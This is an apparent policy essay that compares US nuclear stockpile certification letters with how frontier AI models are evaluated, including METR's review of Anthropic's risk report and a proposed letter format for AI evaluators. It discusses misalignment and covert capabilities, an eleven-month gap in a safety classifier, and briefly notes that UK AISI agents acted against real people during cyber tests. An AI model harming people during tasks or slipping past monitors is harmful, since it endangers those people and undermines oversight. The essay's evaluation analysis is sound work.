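Program managers, helped by dozens of scientists and engineers, draft the reports by summarising what the laboratory has learned from its continuing work, and nobody runs new calculations or experiments for the purpose. NNSA instructs them not to use the reports to lobby for new facilities or upgrades, according to GAO.

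GAO found that members of the director's red team, who challenge the assessment before the director signs, could interview staff without telling management first. Some were retired, which officials thought made them more independent. But the red teams had no budgets and could not run experiments or gather data, so when they found that a conclusion lacked support, somebody else had to supply the missing result. The Livermore teams partly make up for this because they do their own calculations.

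Strategic Command gets advice from its own group of experts, most of them retired from the laboratories, the armed forces or defence contractors. Officials told GAO that the group's June meeting was the only time everyone involved discussed each weapon at a technical level. The commander then states in a letter whether his or her confidence in each weapon type has risen, fallen or stayed the same.

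GAO studied the 2005 and 2006 assessments and found that a cycle took about 14 months and produced seven kinds of report. In the 2005 cycle, the laboratories finished their technical analysis in July, but Congress did not receive the package until the following March. Much of the delay came from writing an executive summary and getting two cabinet secretaries to sign. Some NNSA and laboratory officials doubted that the summary was worth the time, but congressional staff valued it because it helped them compare conclusions from year to year.

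This process is too slow for emergencies and isn't meant for them. Officials told GAO that if a problem suddenly required an explosive test, they would tell the President and Congress immediately rather than wait for the next letter.

### What the law makes the directors answer

The letters began as part of a bargain over the test ban. When President Clinton announced in 1995 that the United States would seek a treaty, one of his conditions was that the President would be prepared to leave it if the Secretaries of Energy and Defense reported that they could no longer certify high confidence in a weapon type critical to the nuclear deterrent. Clinton ordered a yearly report on the stockpile at the same time, and Congress made it a legal requirement in 2002.

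Most older sources cite that law as section 2525 of title 50 of the U.S. Code. In December 2025, the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) moved the nuclear weapons provisions into title 10. The requirement is now section 6117, under *Annual Assessments and Reports to the President and Congress*, and the questions are the same.

Above all, each director must state whether any explosive test is necessary to resolve a problem, so no director can avoid the subject by leaving it out. A director who answers yes must name the test and explain why no alternative would work. Directors must also identify tests that are unnecessary but might be valuable, and report whether the country is ready to carry out any of the tests they name.

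The directors must also judge whether their scientific tools are adequate, and whether the factories' tools are good enough to find and fix problems. They summarise the significant finding investigations and the findings of the red team and the other laboratory's team. They must report anything that made it harder to assess the weapons accurately. The head of Strategic Command also answers the questions about testing, and discusses whether other weapons could fill the role of a defective type.

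Laboratory officials told GAO that if a director said a nuclear test was necessary, they would first consider replacing a component, refurbishing the weapon, retiring some of the weapons or relaxing a military requirement. Preparing a test in Nevada could take 18 months or more. The director's statement would therefore start a long argument, but it would begin with a specific test and a reason for it.

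### The signature and the dissent

McGill signed her first letter on 22 September 2025. "There is a weight that comes with this responsibility," she told Sandia Lab News. When many people contribute to an institution's report, each can assume someone else has checked the difficult part. A director who has to sign has a reason to ask who checked it, and can refuse to sign until someone has. Congress also knows whom to question if the assessment turns out wrong.

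The signature on each letter identifies who made the judgement. The law sets no penalty for a mistaken letter, so a director who signs one mainly risks their reputation. The directors are not independent, because they run the laboratories whose work they are assessing, and some critics consider the letters political.

The law protects disagreement more strongly. The Secretaries must send the President every letter unchanged and give their own views separately. In the package for 2005, the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore disagreed about whether their scientific tools were adequate, and the laboratory directors and the head of Strategic Command disagreed about the long-term need for testing. If they had all needed to agree on one text, it would probably have been vaguer.

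The law protects the red team less well, because the director writes the summary of its findings. At the time of GAO's review, Los Alamos shared those findings only with the director and senior weapons managers, while Livermore and Sandia shared them more widely with staff. In the schedule Shalles gives, Livermore's written reports arrive in December, more than two months after the Los Alamos director has signed, so the director's summary relies on the August briefing. An AI evaluator who copies this arrangement should collect the red team's own text before anyone signs and attach it to the letter.

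Mason (2021), who was director of Los Alamos when he wrote *The state of the nuclear stockpile*, recalls that several of the early letters were unclassified and only a few pages long. The law now requires the whole package to be classified, so although the public learns that a director is confident, only people with clearances can see why.

### Monitoring and incidents at AI companies

Every copy of an AI model is identical when it leaves the developer, so there is little point in inspecting a sample of copies. People use them in different ways, however, and the closest equivalent to surveillance is to examine a sample of that use. Random sampling works badly for rare events. If one conversation in a million involves a serious attempt to build a weapon, a reviewer would have to read 2.3 million conversations for a 90 per cent chance of finding one.

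Developers therefore rely on classifiers, which are programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. A classifier can check everything, but people who review only what it flags won't learn what it misses. For example, the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes how Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier. Anthropic retroactively raised its rating of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than "low".

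A weapons laboratory would treat a gap like this as a significant finding. Its investigators would ask what caused the gap, which models and users it affected, whether other safeguards had the same weakness, and what needed to change. The director's letter would list the investigation while it was still open. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the gap, but it did so in a long report about the previous six months. A government evaluator would want an incident report as soon as the company found the problem, and a fuller account once it knew the cause.

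Regular checks might also have found the gap sooner. An evaluator could test the safeguards with known dangerous requests every week and count how many get through. Unlike random sampling, this doesn't depend on catching a rare event, though it tests only the kinds of request the evaluator has thought of. Evaluators should report their own incidents too, as UK AISI did when its agents acted against real people during cyber tests.

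### System cards, risk reports and safety cases

When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, which describes the model's tests and their results. A risk report covers all of a company's relevant models over a period, including some it has not released. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is 186 pages long and covers February to July. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz writes that he was sceptical of such reports at first but changed his mind because the company revealed a lot of information it did not have to, some of it alarming.

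The report breaks its argument into numbered claims, which is a good format because an outside reviewer can attack one claim at a time. The first claim in the part on misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The report later lists as a limitation that those capabilities might be stronger than Anthropic believes. The same part includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model. This review may catch errors, but it should not count as an independent challenge.

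The structure resembles a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) lists four components: the objectives, the arguments that the system meets them, the evidence, and the scope within which the argument holds. The developer must assume the system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise. An independent reviewer then examines the case before it goes to decision-makers.

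In their illustration, the risk is unacceptable if the chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people reaches one in ten million a year. The developer allows for the improvements in prompting and tools expected over a year, and for a limited amount of extra training. Once the model exceeds either allowance, the safety case expires, whatever the date, and the developer must prepare a new one.

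*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" without enough of the practice. In the industries that developed safety cases, starting with British nuclear power in 1965, engineers begin the case early in the design and revise it until they retire the system. AI researchers mostly argue for safety at the end, because tests found nothing wrong. The paper compares this with aircraft, which are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, not because test flights didn't end in crashes. It warns that a case written at the end can become "paper safety", a document that merely approves what the developer has already decided to do.

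Their criticism also applies to government evaluators, who often first see a model after training is over. The laboratories partly avoid this problem because they don't start certification again every September. GAO explains that a weapon stays certified until a laboratory withdraws the certification or the weapon leaves service. AI developers could treat a safety case the same way, by beginning one full argument during development and then holding short, frequent reviews of whatever has changed.

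### METR's challenge to Anthropic

The most thorough published challenge to one of these company reports came from the non-profit evaluator METR in November 2026. It concerned the section on automated research, which covers the danger that AI will make AI development too fast for anyone to manage. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the threshold for this in Anthropic's safety policy. It is met when progress is, or the company expects it to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

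METR saw far more than an ordinary outside reviewer would. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that from 12 August to 29 October Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, internal training data and time with its researchers. METR also read a private version of the risk report. Anthropic acknowledged in the public version that AI had sped up its work significantly, but by less than a factor of two. Its central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators.

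METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The two organisations had much the same evidence and differed mainly over how to describe an estimate of 1.97 against a threshold of 2. METR later wrote that a true rate for October of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. With that much uncertainty, nobody could say with confidence which side of the threshold the company was on. METR pointed out that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

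Cotra reports that in early November Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The company's wording in August therefore mattered. A public version of an assessment may have to leave out evidence, but it should express the same confidence as the private version.

The review also shows how much a developer can control what the public learns. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on the same day, states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers go faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing, but readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal" (quoted in Brinsa).

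The nuclear letters are even more secret, but the President and the relevant people in Congress receive them in full. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) endorses the writer Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic so that legislators could read the whole report. Routinely delivering it to a government evaluator would be simpler and would still protect trade secrets from competitors.

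In October, METR staff did a lighter review of the section on misalignment, working only from Anthropic's internal version of the report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed the review but did neither, and METR expects different terms in future. Even an unused veto is a problem, because readers see only the reviews that a company has allowed. In the nuclear system, the Secretaries can't change or stop a director's letter.

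Outside challenge has nevertheless had some effect. Anthropic argued in its February report that the risk from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR (2026) then updated its review to cover changes it expected the company to make. By August, the company rated the risk "low" rather than very low.

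### A letter for AI evaluators

The nuclear law's questions need surprisingly little rewriting for AI:

| Question for a laboratory director | Version for an AI evaluator |
|---|---|
| Is each weapon type safe and reliable, and will it perform? | How much serious harm could each model do or help someone do, including models that only the developer's staff use? |
| Is an explosive test necessary, which one, and why would nothing else do? | Is a further test necessary, which one, and why is the present evidence not enough? |
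| Which other tests might be valuable? | Which optional tests would reduce the uncertainty most? |
| Is the country ready to carry out the tests? | Does the evaluator have the access, staff and secure facilities to run them? |
| Are the scientific tools adequate? | Can the current tests still distinguish a dangerous model from a safer one? |
| What did the red team and the other laboratory find? | What did the critics conclude, in their own words? |
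| Which significant findings were active this year? | Which incidents and failed safeguards are under investigation? |
| What made the assessment harder? | What did the developer withhold, delay or redact? |

Fixed questions stop an assessor from writing only about the subjects with good answers, and they allow comparison between companies. METR tried something similar in a pilot, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during the same month.

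The question about a further test is the most valuable one to copy. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5 in June, it ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's ability. METR reported that it would need to develop more hard tasks to set a limit by testing alone. It still judged, from trends and some information from Anthropic, that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. Laboratory directors reason the same way without explosive tests. METR volunteered that it needed more tasks, but an evaluator with a legal duty to answer the question would have to disclose such a need every time.

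As models improve, evaluators may often report that another test is needed, and readers would soon stop noticing unless the answer had consequences. A government could require the developer to take temporary measures until someone has run the test, such as limiting access, disabling certain tools or delaying the release. The laboratories would similarly consider other remedies before a nuclear test explosion. The evaluator would also have to name a particular test, because "more research" is too vague for anyone to finish.

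A senior executive should sign the developer's assessment, and the head of CAISI or UK AISI should sign a separate letter with the critics' findings attached. Anthropic already has a suitable official in its responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, who responded publicly to METR's report. The minister or cabinet secretary who has to decide should receive both letters unaltered, so that they can see where the executive and the evaluator disagree.

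### Replacing the calendar with events

A twelve-month cycle is too slow for AI models. It suits weapons that age over decades, though even for them the paperwork takes longer than a year. Anthropic's February 2026 report covered Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. By June, METR was reporting on Mythos 5, and by late September, Opus 5.5 had a system card. On the timetable GAO described, an assessment of Opus 4.6 would reach Congress in 2027, when hardly anyone would need it.

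A better trigger is the day a new model becomes available to most of the developer's own staff. Brinsa calls this date one of the most useful in METR's assessment, because a model can be in use inside a company long before the public hears of it. The date is also hard to dispute. Anthropic's threshold of doubled progress is a sensible additional trigger, but Anthropic's own experts and METR could not agree on whether the company had reached it.

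Changes to an existing model should also prompt a review. For extra training, Buhl and colleagues suggest a limit of 10 per cent of the computing used for the original training. Giving the model powerful new tools, loosening its safeguards or opening it to many more people should prompt a review too. So should a new technique that draws more ability out of the model than the evaluator allowed for. In the earlier example of a hacking test, the evaluator allowed for 12 percentage points. If someone published a method that raised the score by 15 points, the old assessment would no longer hold, even though the developer had changed nothing.

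A serious incident should reopen the assessment of every model that shares the failed safeguard, because a flaw in the safeguard's design would affect all of them. Most of these reviews could be short. If only the tools have changed, the evaluator can retest the abilities that depend on them and keep the rest of the argument unchanged.

These triggers depend on somebody noticing the event and reporting it. Anthropic took a long time to notice its classifier gap, and no trigger would have worked until it did. The developer should therefore have to notify the evaluator within days of any listed event, and the evaluator should decide whether it requires a new assessment. Both people should also have to sign again within perhaps three months of the previous letter, even if nothing seems to have happened.

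## Outside reviews and disputes over the laboratories' confidence

Hardly anyone outside the weapons programme can see the evidence behind the directors' yearly letters. Reis writes that stewardship entrusted the stockpile to the laboratories' "scientific competence and integrity". Miller similarly says that confidence in the weapons rests on the credibility of individuals and the integrity of the process. But competent, honest people can share a mistake that a nuclear test might have exposed. Since 1992 outsiders have had to rely on public arguments between former insiders and on the few review panels with access to secret data.

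### Schneider against Miller

Mark Schneider, a former Pentagon official who now works at the think tank National Institute for Public Policy, began the latest argument in September 2025 with *The Case for Resumed Nuclear Testing*. Miller's paper two months later quoted and answered it. Schneider restated his case at a symposium that December, and the institute published the speakers' remarks in *Should the United States Resume Nuclear Testing?* (2026).

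Schneider objects that engineers test almost every finished product before putting it into service. He compares most stewardship work to delivering new aircraft that nobody has flown. Miller answers in a footnote that almost all modern aircraft fly as designed the first time. That record supports simulation, but it wouldn't persuade an airline to buy an untested aircraft. Miller's stronger reply is that the refurbished warheads aren't new. They are closer to overhauled aircraft of a type that has flown for years.

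Schneider also cites the previous halt in US nuclear testing, from 1958 to 1961. He quotes a 1987 report to Congress, with Miller as lead author, which found that "a large fraction" of the W47 warheads for Polaris submarine missiles would have been duds. A third of the weapons fielded after 1958 needed further nuclear tests to resolve problems. Miller now replies that most of these faults came from the early development of modern weapons and are extremely unlikely to recur. That is plausible for the present stockpile but less reassuring about the next warheads, which, as he says, will differ in some details from anything the country has exploded.

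Schneider says that nobody has shown that the laboratories can predict how the weapons would perform in their present, aged state, and that nobody can show it without nuclear tests. Miller says that the programme makes such predictions regularly, but making a prediction doesn't show that it is right. The laboratories have shown that their predictions about materials and parts are right. For a whole exploding weapon, they can check their predictions only against the old tests, whose results they already know. Schneider is right about this gap. Whether it matters depends on how large the margins are, and those figures are secret.

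Thomas Scheber, another former Pentagon official, described two cases to the symposium. One warhead still in the stockpile failed a nuclear test before 1992, for reasons that he says remain unexplained. The laboratories changed its design and servicing but never ran another test to confirm the repair. The second warhead had a movable part that let the military choose between different outputs. Because of doubts about the part, the laboratories locked it in one position, which made the warhead less useful. Scheber admits that he has not had access to detailed reliability data for some years, so the first warhead's failure may since have been explained.

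His second case helps explain what a director means by saying that no test is necessary. The director may mean that the weapon works as designed, or that the country has found an acceptable way to do without the doubtful feature. Both are legitimate answers to the question in the law, but a reader who sees only the conclusion cannot tell which one the director means.

On other points, an outsider can't judge the argument. Schneider says safety rules prevent the laboratories from making the weapons more robust. Miller says the laboratories have other ways to do this and have used them whenever necessary, but he doesn't describe them.

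They also disagree about cost. Schneider claims that one year's operating budget for the National Ignition Facility, about $400 million, would pay for enough tests to assure the stockpile. Miller replies that nuclear testing cost $548 million in 1985, or about $1.65 billion in today's money, which is half the weapons agency's current budget for research, testing and engineering. However, that paid for a full Cold War programme, while Schneider is asking for a small one. Neither estimates the cost of three or four tests, including preparing the Nevada site.

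### Who gains from the answer

Schneider's most serious charge is that certification has become "a quasi-political exercise" and that "vested interests have developed at the labs". Miller responds by describing the safeguards: the other laboratory's team, the red team, and the separate panel that advises Strategic Command. He says that every step was extremely intense in his experience. His testimony is useful evidence about the procedure, but it doesn't address the charge directly, because most of the participants have spent their careers in the same programme.

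The best evidence for the charge comes from Franklin Miller, a senior Pentagon official in the 1990s. He told the symposium that he had wanted the test ban treaty to allow extremely small nuclear tests. The laboratory directors supported the idea. By his account, Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary then threatened them with massive budget cuts, and "they caved". Miller is recalling events thirty years later, and he was on the losing side, but he accepts the directors' present judgement that no test is needed, so he has little reason to discredit them.

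Critics of nuclear weapons make a similar charge. *The Stockpile Stewardship Charade*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes the programme as a political payoff that ended the laboratories' long resistance to a test ban, and argues that strictly technical requirements had little to do with its design. Schneider wants the country to test again, while these critics think the laboratories invented a new reason to keep doing their old work. Both agree that the directors had a financial reason to accept the bargain.

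This is a good reason to check the laboratories' judgement, but it doesn't show that the judgement is wrong. It isn't clear which answer would bring the laboratories more money today. A return to testing might take money from the laser and the supercomputers, as Miller fears, or Congress might add new money, as Scheber would like. Miller argued for testing when his laboratory depended on it and switched to stewardship once the laboratory depended on that instead. The tools also improved enormously in between, so either the laboratory's interests or the better tools may explain his change of position.

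President Trump's October 2025 order to resume testing put some pressure on officials to tell him that tests were needed. The laboratory directors had already signed that year's letters, so the letters are not evidence of how they responded to that pressure. But months after the order, the head of Strategic Command and the Energy Secretary both endorsed the existing finding that tests were not needed.

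### What overconfidence would look like

As part of his defence, Miller concedes that overconfidence is the laboratories' main risk. He asks whether the people making the judgements understand what they don't know. He thinks a few successful demonstration tests could make them more overconfident. Designers would learn humility, he argues, only from a long programme of difficult designs in which they were allowed to fail, but he considers such a programme unnecessary and too expensive.

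Some invented numbers show how far his argument goes. Suppose an outsider thinks it equally likely that the laboratories judge their weapons well, and 98 per cent of tests would succeed, or that they are overconfident, and only 80 per cent would. One successful test raises the outsider's confidence that the laboratories judge well from 50 per cent to 55, and three successes raise it to 65. If the first test fails instead, that confidence falls from 50 per cent to 9.

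Miller is therefore right that a few successes would prove little, but he says too little about the value of a failure. On these numbers, the outsider should give the first test an 11 per cent chance of failing, and a failure would be the most important news about the stockpile in decades. The calculation also shows why officials should avoid testing the weapon they are surest of. That test would be less likely to fail, and a success would hardly change anyone's mind.

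Instead of tests, Miller recommends that the government order an extensive external review of the basis for confidence, with access to all the secret data. He wants it to cover at least the fragile factories, the ageing designs and the laboratories' overconfidence. This recommendation makes his paper more credible, since he could have stopped after calling the annual process robust. Schneider should want the review too, because most of his public evidence dates from the early decades of the programme.

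A review could settle some of their disagreements without revealing secrets. Miller says modern codes have explained many old anomalies. The reviewers could check whether Scheber's failed test is one of them and publish a yes or no.

### Testing policy since October 2025

Trump announced that he had ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. The next day Richard Correll, his nominee to lead Strategic Command, told senators that he was "absolutely confident" in the arsenal, according to Breaking Defense's *US nuclear arsenal currently safe, reliable* (2025). Correll added that the order did not necessarily mean exploding a weapon. Energy Secretary Chris Wright soon said the tests under discussion would not be nuclear explosions.

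The administration has not ruled such explosions out. In March 2026 its top arms control official told a Senate panel that it was still working out how to carry out the order, according to Navy Times' *Nominee to head US nuclear forces sees no need for warhead tests* (2026). In May, Senator Jacky Rosen of Nevada questioned Energy Secretary Wright at a hearing. Her office's *Rosen Pushes Energy Secretary to Admit Explosive Nuclear Testing is Not Needed* (2026) quotes him as saying that the reliability of the weapons does not require explosive testing, but that "there may be other reasons" for the President to want a test. On 30 September NNSA set off an underground explosion in Nevada, but it used chemical explosives and was meant to improve the detection of small nuclear tests elsewhere (NNSA, 2026).

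The case for testing has meanwhile moved away from reliability. Schneider (2026), in *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing*, argues for it mainly on the grounds that Russia and China have tested in secret. The American government says that China carried out a test on 22 June 2020. Monitors for the test ban treaty recorded two very small seismic events that day, twelve seconds apart. Russia and China deny the accusations, and some experts doubt them. If the accusations are true, the tests may give the President a political or military reason to respond, but they are not evidence that an American warhead would fail.

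Some opponents of testing want technical judgement to decide whether a test goes ahead. The Federation of American Scientists' *Introducing Certification of Technical Necessity for Resumption of Nuclear Explosive Testing* proposes that Congress require proof of a technical need before any explosive test. This would prevent tests done only for show. It would also give the laboratories' confidence more weight than it has now, so an outside check on that confidence would be more important.

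### The Foster panel

Miller says the last review of the kind he wants was in 1999. It was the first report of a congressional panel chaired by John Foster, and it criticised the laboratories for abandoning dual revalidation. The panel published its last report, *Expectations for the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Stewardship Program*, in 2002.

The panel's five members had plenty of expertise but also close ties to the programme. Foster had directed Livermore, Harold Agnew had directed Los Alamos, and James Schlesinger had been secretary of both defence and energy. Over three years they watched the annual process, talked to dozens of people at the laboratories, factories and government departments, and reviewed the country's readiness to test.

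Congress had asked whether the annual process could sustain confidence in the stockpile. The panel said it could in the short run, mainly because the United States had tested the existing warheads before the moratorium and many of the people who had tested them were still at work. It said the process could not do so in the long run, because age and repair were changing the weapons and the old tests would eventually no longer be relevant. "We do not know when that will happen," the members wrote. They also found that the Energy Department judged its new scientific tools by their technical achievements and had no adequate criteria for whether the tools helped to maintain the stockpile.

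The panel compared the task with buying conventional munitions, which often perform worse in combat than expected, even after extensive testing. This weakens Schneider's suggestion that testing the finished product is enough. It is also a reason for caution in relying on Miller's account, because people who misjudge weapons they have tested could misjudge untested ones too.

Several of the panel's recommendations became practice, though the panel was not solely responsible. It wanted a red team inside each laboratory to look for what might fail, and stronger reviews between the laboratories. It also thought the annual process was too narrow because it covered only whether a problem required a test, and it wanted directors to discuss what a test might contribute. Later in 2002, Congress made the annual assessment a legal requirement and included red teams. Under current law, directors also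 identify tests that might be valuable even though they aren't necessary. The two design laboratories began assessing each other's weapons every year in 2008.

Its more expensive advice had less effect. It told NNSA to clear the backlog of inspections within two years, but GAO found a backlog at Pantex five years later. It also wanted the country to be able to conduct a nuclear test within three months to a year, when the actual lead time was two to three years. According to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 29 No. 38*, a full test would still take 24 to 36 months to prepare, though a simple one would take six to ten months.

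The members' backgrounds didn't make them lenient. While he was on the panel, Agnew told a newspaper that putting redesigned weapons into the stockpile without testing them was "nonsense". But people who had directed the laboratories during the testing era had their own reasons to value nuclear tests. A panel made up entirely of physicists who had built the stockpile stewardship program might have been just as expert and reached a more reassuring conclusion. Congress could have learned more by including both groups and publishing their disagreements.

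### JASON on plutonium

The JASON panel, which reviewed QMU a few years later, also examined the narrower question of how long a weapon's plutonium parts last. Plutonium slowly decays, which leaves helium inside the metal and disturbs its structure. The laboratories could not wait a century to see the result, so they made samples age faster by adding a more radioactive form of plutonium.

JASON reviewed the laboratories' work in 2006, with access to secret data, and concluded that the plutonium in most types of weapon had a minimum lifetime of more than 100 years, and that the laboratories had ways to deal with the problem in the others. This removed the most urgent technical argument for replacing the plutonium parts in large numbers. In 2019 the group was less reassuring. It found that research on ageing had not had enough priority over the previous decade, and called for a concentrated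 programme of experiments. It also urged the government to restart production of the parts as quickly as possible, as insurance.

The earlier answer may have contributed to the neglect that JASON later criticised, since a problem a century away rarely gets much money. In both reviews, the members judged the laboratories' evidence and ran no ageing experiments themselves. They could find a weak argument or a missing experiment, but could not check whether the samples had behaved as the laboratories reported.

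Critics have also questioned the group's independence. Mello (1995), in *Stockpile Stewardship*, complained that many members, including the chairman, Sidney Drell, had close connections with the Energy Department. He also objected that the department had not asked JASON, in its early review of the stewardship programme, which projects were essential or worth their cost. The second objection is more damaging. The 2019 letter shows that JASON will criticise the programme that consults it, but even a completely independent group can't report on questions it isn't allowed to study.

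Outside reviewers can also be denied access. Neugeboren (2026), in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*, reports that the chair of a federal safety board wrote to Congress about the Nevada test site, where officials had refused to let the board see unredacted reports, schedules of highly hazardous work and operational databases. The board's concern is safety at the site, not whether the weapons would work. Still, if an official watchdog can be denied access there, a temporary panel should not rely on goodwill to get it.

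### Checking an AI evaluation that nobody can publish

Government evaluators of AI have good reasons to keep some results secret. A full report on how a model helped someone plan a cyberattack would also help the next attacker. But evaluators can easily keep more secret than they need to, and the United States has not even published the framework under which it tests new models. Three substitutes for full publication would give the public some reason to trust the results.

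A government could let outside reviewers with security clearances see everything, and publish their answers to a few fixed questions. The Foster panel's questions adapt well to AI as "Are the evaluator's methods good enough for today's models?" and "Will they be good enough for the models expected in two years?" At any time in the past few years, reviewers could plausibly have answered yes to the first and no to the second, and publishing those answers would not help an attacker. The panel should include someone who has publicly disputed the evaluator's conclusions, and it should be free to add questions and to announce any refusal of access. The public would still have to trust the panel, and could not tell whether its members had missed the same thing as the evaluators.

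Evaluators could also publish their methods while keeping the results secret. GAO needed no secret data to complain that the weapons laboratories had never defined a "significant" margin, because the omission was visible in Goodwin and Juzaitis's published paper. An AI evaluator could release its scoring rules, its elicitation procedure and the test tasks it no longer uses. It should keep its current tasks secret, since developers might train their models on them. Outside experts could then find flaws in the method, but they would not know whether the evaluators had followed it. For example, the staff might have had time for only three days of elicitation when the published procedure called for three weeks.

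Evaluators could test their own judgement by recording predictions of what users will get from a new model, a test the weapons laboratories can no longer run for a whole weapon. If the predictions are sensitive, the evaluator can keep the file secret and publish only its digital fingerprint before the model's release. The fingerprint is a short code that reveals nothing about the contents but would no longer match if anyone changed a word. Six months later the cleared panel would open the file and score the predictions.

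Suppose the evaluator made 20 separate predictions, was 90 per cent sure of each, and got 14 right. If its confidence were justified, it would do that badly only about 1 per cent of the time, so the panel could reasonably call it overconfident. The panel would need to score every file, because otherwise the evaluator could leave out those with wrong predictions. It would also have to check that the predictions were not too easy, because getting easy ones right proves little, as does a demonstration test of a warhead already known to be reliable.

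Even an excellent score would apply only to events that happen often enough to be counted. An evaluator might forecast ordinary fraud and hacking very well for years and still be wrong about the chance of a catastrophe. If it put that chance at one in 100,000 a year and the true figure was one in 1,000, ten years without a catastrophe would be almost equally likely under either figure.

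## Staff, money and access at the laboratories and at AI evaluators

An AI evaluator needs staff, money and access to form a judgement that a review panel can check. The weapons laboratories have had all three for decades, and much of their credibility depends on them. CAISI has a small budget and no permanent director, and it can test unreleased American models only when their developers agree.

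### Government sites, private employers

The US government owns the laboratories' sites, their equipment and the weapons, but contractors run the laboratories and employ the staff. The University of California ran Los Alamos alone for more than sixty years, until 2006. A partnership of the university, Texas A&M and the research organisation Battelle took over in 2018, and a Honeywell subsidiary has run Sandia since 2017. Scientists can therefore spend their careers on secret government projects without joining the civil service or accepting its pay scales.

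Working for a contractor also gives laboratory directors some independence from the politicians who read their letters. An energy secretary can dismiss a department official more easily than a laboratory director. But NNSA grades each contractor every year, pays a fee that depends partly on the grade, and can eventually hire a different contractor.

All three laboratories are federally funded research and development centres, which the government sponsors for long-term technical work that it can't easily do itself or buy from ordinary companies. The agreements that set up such centres restrict outside work (Federation of American Scientists, *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, 2026), so the centres don't depend on money from companies whose products they might assess.

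Steady funding lets people work on one problem for a very long time, as Omar Hurricane's team did with an anomaly in the weapons codes. People can learn weapon design only at the laboratories. A new physicist needs a security clearance before seeing a real design, learns the work from older designers and old test records, and has only one other American laboratory to move to. AI evaluators cannot rely on a lack of other employers to keep their staff, because the developers they test want the same people and can pay them far more.

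The laboratories also own their computers. Livermore's El Capitan, the world's fastest supercomputer when it entered the rankings in November 2024, cost about $600 million, which is about forty times CAISI's 2026 budget.

The laboratories' experience comes with a conflict of interest, because the people who assess the weapons work for the institutions that designed them. A director who reports a serious flaw is criticising the laboratory's own product. The laboratory also has an incentive to report flaws, however, because it would get much of the work of fixing them. The other laboratory's team and the red team exist partly to correct for this conflict. CAISI and UK AISI don't build frontier models, so they don't have the same conflict, but they also have less inside knowledge.

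### CAISI and UK AISI in December 2026

The Biden administration founded the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025, and its official name is now CAISSI.

ABC News puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article in Transformer, gives about $15 million for this year. The higher figure includes half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, which CAISI is spreading over two years. When the loan runs out, the budget will return to $10 million unless Congress acts. ABC News puts CAISI's budget at about an eighth of UK AISI's, while Transformer says UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding. Both comparisons imply that UK AISI gets between $80 million and $90 million a year. UK AISI also has more than three times as many staff as CAISI and has advertised priority access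 to the British government's AI supercomputers.

CAISI's leadership has been unstable. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. Transformer reports that people attributed his removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST has since also been acting director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could soften findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the President might bring the centre more influence and money.

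CAISI still has good people. Transformer describes its technical staff as among the strongest in Washington, and its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led OpenAI's work on alignment. According to NIST, evaluators from across government can also join its tests, and a task force of specialists from several agencies regularly gives it feedback. Its agreements with developers allow testing in classified settings, but its mandate, as NIST describes it, is to lead only unclassified evaluations.

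A small evaluator also has to rely on partners in industry. CAISI chose chemistry as the subject of the DualChem benchmark, according to FedScoop, and Scale AI built it, with 600 expert-curated questions. Scale then ran about 30 frontier models on it. The models answered roughly half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67 per cent. They usually answered even when they had identified that a question might have a harmful use. The work is useful, and CAISI would have struggled to pay for it alone. But Meta, which develops frontier models, bought a 49 per cent stake in Scale in 2025. An evaluator that gets its tests from a company partly owned by a developer should at least have someone else check them.

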